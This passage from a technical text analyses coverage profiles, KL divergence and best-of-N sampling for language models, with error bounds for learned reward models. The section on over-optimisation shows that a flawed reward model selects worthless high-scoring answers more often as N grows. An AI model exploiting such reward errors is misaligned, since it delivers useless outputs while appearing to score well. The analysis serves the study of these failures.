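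Here π̂ is the pre-trained model, the prompt x comes from a fixed distribution, and the answer y comes from π, the policy we want π̂ to cover. A lower value is better. If the model cannot produce good answers to 5 per cent of prompts, the maximum ratio is infinite, but the profile may be only 0.05.

The profile is closely connected to best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose a prompt has one correct answer. The chance that 100 draws all miss it is 0.6 per cent if the model gives it with probability 1/20, and 90 per cent if the probability is 1/1,000. Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-N works well when the model's coverage profile is good and cannot work well otherwise, and that N draws correspond, up to constants, to a ratio of N.

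The KL divergence gives only a loose guarantee on the profile:

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

With a KL divergence of 2, guaranteeing a profile of 0.1 takes more than a billion draws. The divergence tends to grow with the length of the answer, so the number of draws this bound requires can grow exponentially with length.

Chen and colleagues show that pre-training can achieve good coverage even when the KL divergence is infinite. In their simplest example, an answer is either 0 or 1. Suppose the true probability of a 1 is 0.001 and there are 500 training examples. There is a 61 per cent chance that none of them is a 1, in which case the fitted model gives 1 a probability of zero. The KL divergence and the maximum ratio are then infinite, but the profile is only 0.001 for every N. Their main theorem extends this to general model classes and shows that the profile can improve with more data without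 the dependence on answer length that affects the KL divergence.

They also trained models on a reasoning task about graphs. The KL divergence kept improving during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. Both measures predicted best-of-N performance about equally well for small N, but the coverage profile predicted it better for large N. The checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with the lowest KL divergence was therefore a worse starting point for best-of-N than one chosen for coverage.

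This comparison was possible because the experimenters knew the distribution that generated the data. For ordinary text, nobody knows the true probability of an answer, so neither the KL divergence nor the profile can be estimated in general, as Chen and colleagues note. The exception is when one model learns from another whose probabilities are available.

They propose choosing between checkpoints with a tournament that uses only the models' own probabilities. For each pair, it measures the share of test examples to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. The winner is the checkpoint whose largest share against any rival is smallest. They prove that the winner's coverage is nearly as good as the best candidate's, though at a larger value of N. Because the tournament only compares checkpoints with each other, it can miss a weakness they all share. If every checkpoint gives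 the same good answers almost no probability, all of them may score well.

The profile may also overstate the difficulty of reasoning tasks. Suppose a model gets the right final answer 10 per cent of the time, through millions of different derivations. A policy that always writes one of those derivations may have a ratio in the billions, but the ratio for the final answer is only 10. Chen and colleagues suggest an answer-level profile for tasks where only the final answer matters.

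### Over-optimising a reward model

These results assume that best-of-N selects with the correct reward. If it uses a learned reward model, the earlier argument about proxy objectives applies. An answer can be selected only if it appears among the N draws, so its probability of being selected is at most N × π_ref(y | x). The coefficient of the best-of-N policy is therefore at most N, whatever the reward model. This is one case where a designer knows a bound in advance. The reward model's average error on the chosen answers is therefore at most N times its average error on the reference model's answers.

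A larger N therefore makes it easier to find good answers but weakens the guarantee. Suppose that 5 per cent of the reference model's answers are good, and that 0.1 per cent are worthless but get the highest score from a flawed reward model, which otherwise prefers good answers:

| Draws | Good answer with the correct reward | Good answer with the flawed model | Worthless answer with the flawed model |
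|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 37% | 63% |

Better coverage by the pre-trained model would help, because the designer could then use a smaller N, but it would not correct the reward model's errors. The coverage profile also gives little warning of these errors, since an answer that makes up 0.1 per cent of the distribution can change the profile by at most 0.001.

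When developers fine-tune a model instead of selecting among its answers, no such limit of N applies. In their work on step-by-step verification, Jia and colleagues bound the error of a reward model that learns from the total reward of each trajectory. For n trajectories of H steps and a class 𝓡 of possible reward functions, the error in a policy's estimated return is at most of order

H^(3/2) × √( C_π × log(|𝓡|/δ) / n )

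Here C_π is the largest state-action ratio at any step. Earlier analyses used the ratio for whole trajectories, which can be exponentially larger. Jia and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model.

The improvement disappears if the state is the entire text so far, because the ratio at the last step then equals the ratio for the whole answer. The guarantee for training on a fixed learned reward also requires all-policy coverage, although Jia and colleagues note that pessimism can reduce this to coverage of a single policy.

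### Prompts unlike those in training

The ratio for answers leaves out the prompts. Prompts play the same role here as levels did earlier, so the full density ratio is again the ratio for the answer multiplied by how many times more common the prompt is in deployment than in training.

Suppose medical questions make up 1 per cent of the prompts used to train the reward model but half of the prompts in deployment. If the mix of questions within each group stays the same, the first factor is 50 for medical questions. With best-of-100 sampling, the full coefficient can reach 5,000. Chen and colleagues assume that prompts have the same distribution in pre-training and later use, and say that dropping this assumption would require an additional coefficient for the mismatch.

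We cannot compute that additional coefficient from the model. A language model gives probabilities for answers to any prompt, so the second factor can equal 1, its best value, even on prompts that training never included. This happens if fine-tuning left the model's behaviour on those prompts unchanged. A value of 1 shows that the model behaves the same as the reference model on those prompts, but not that anyone has checked which objective it pursues on them.
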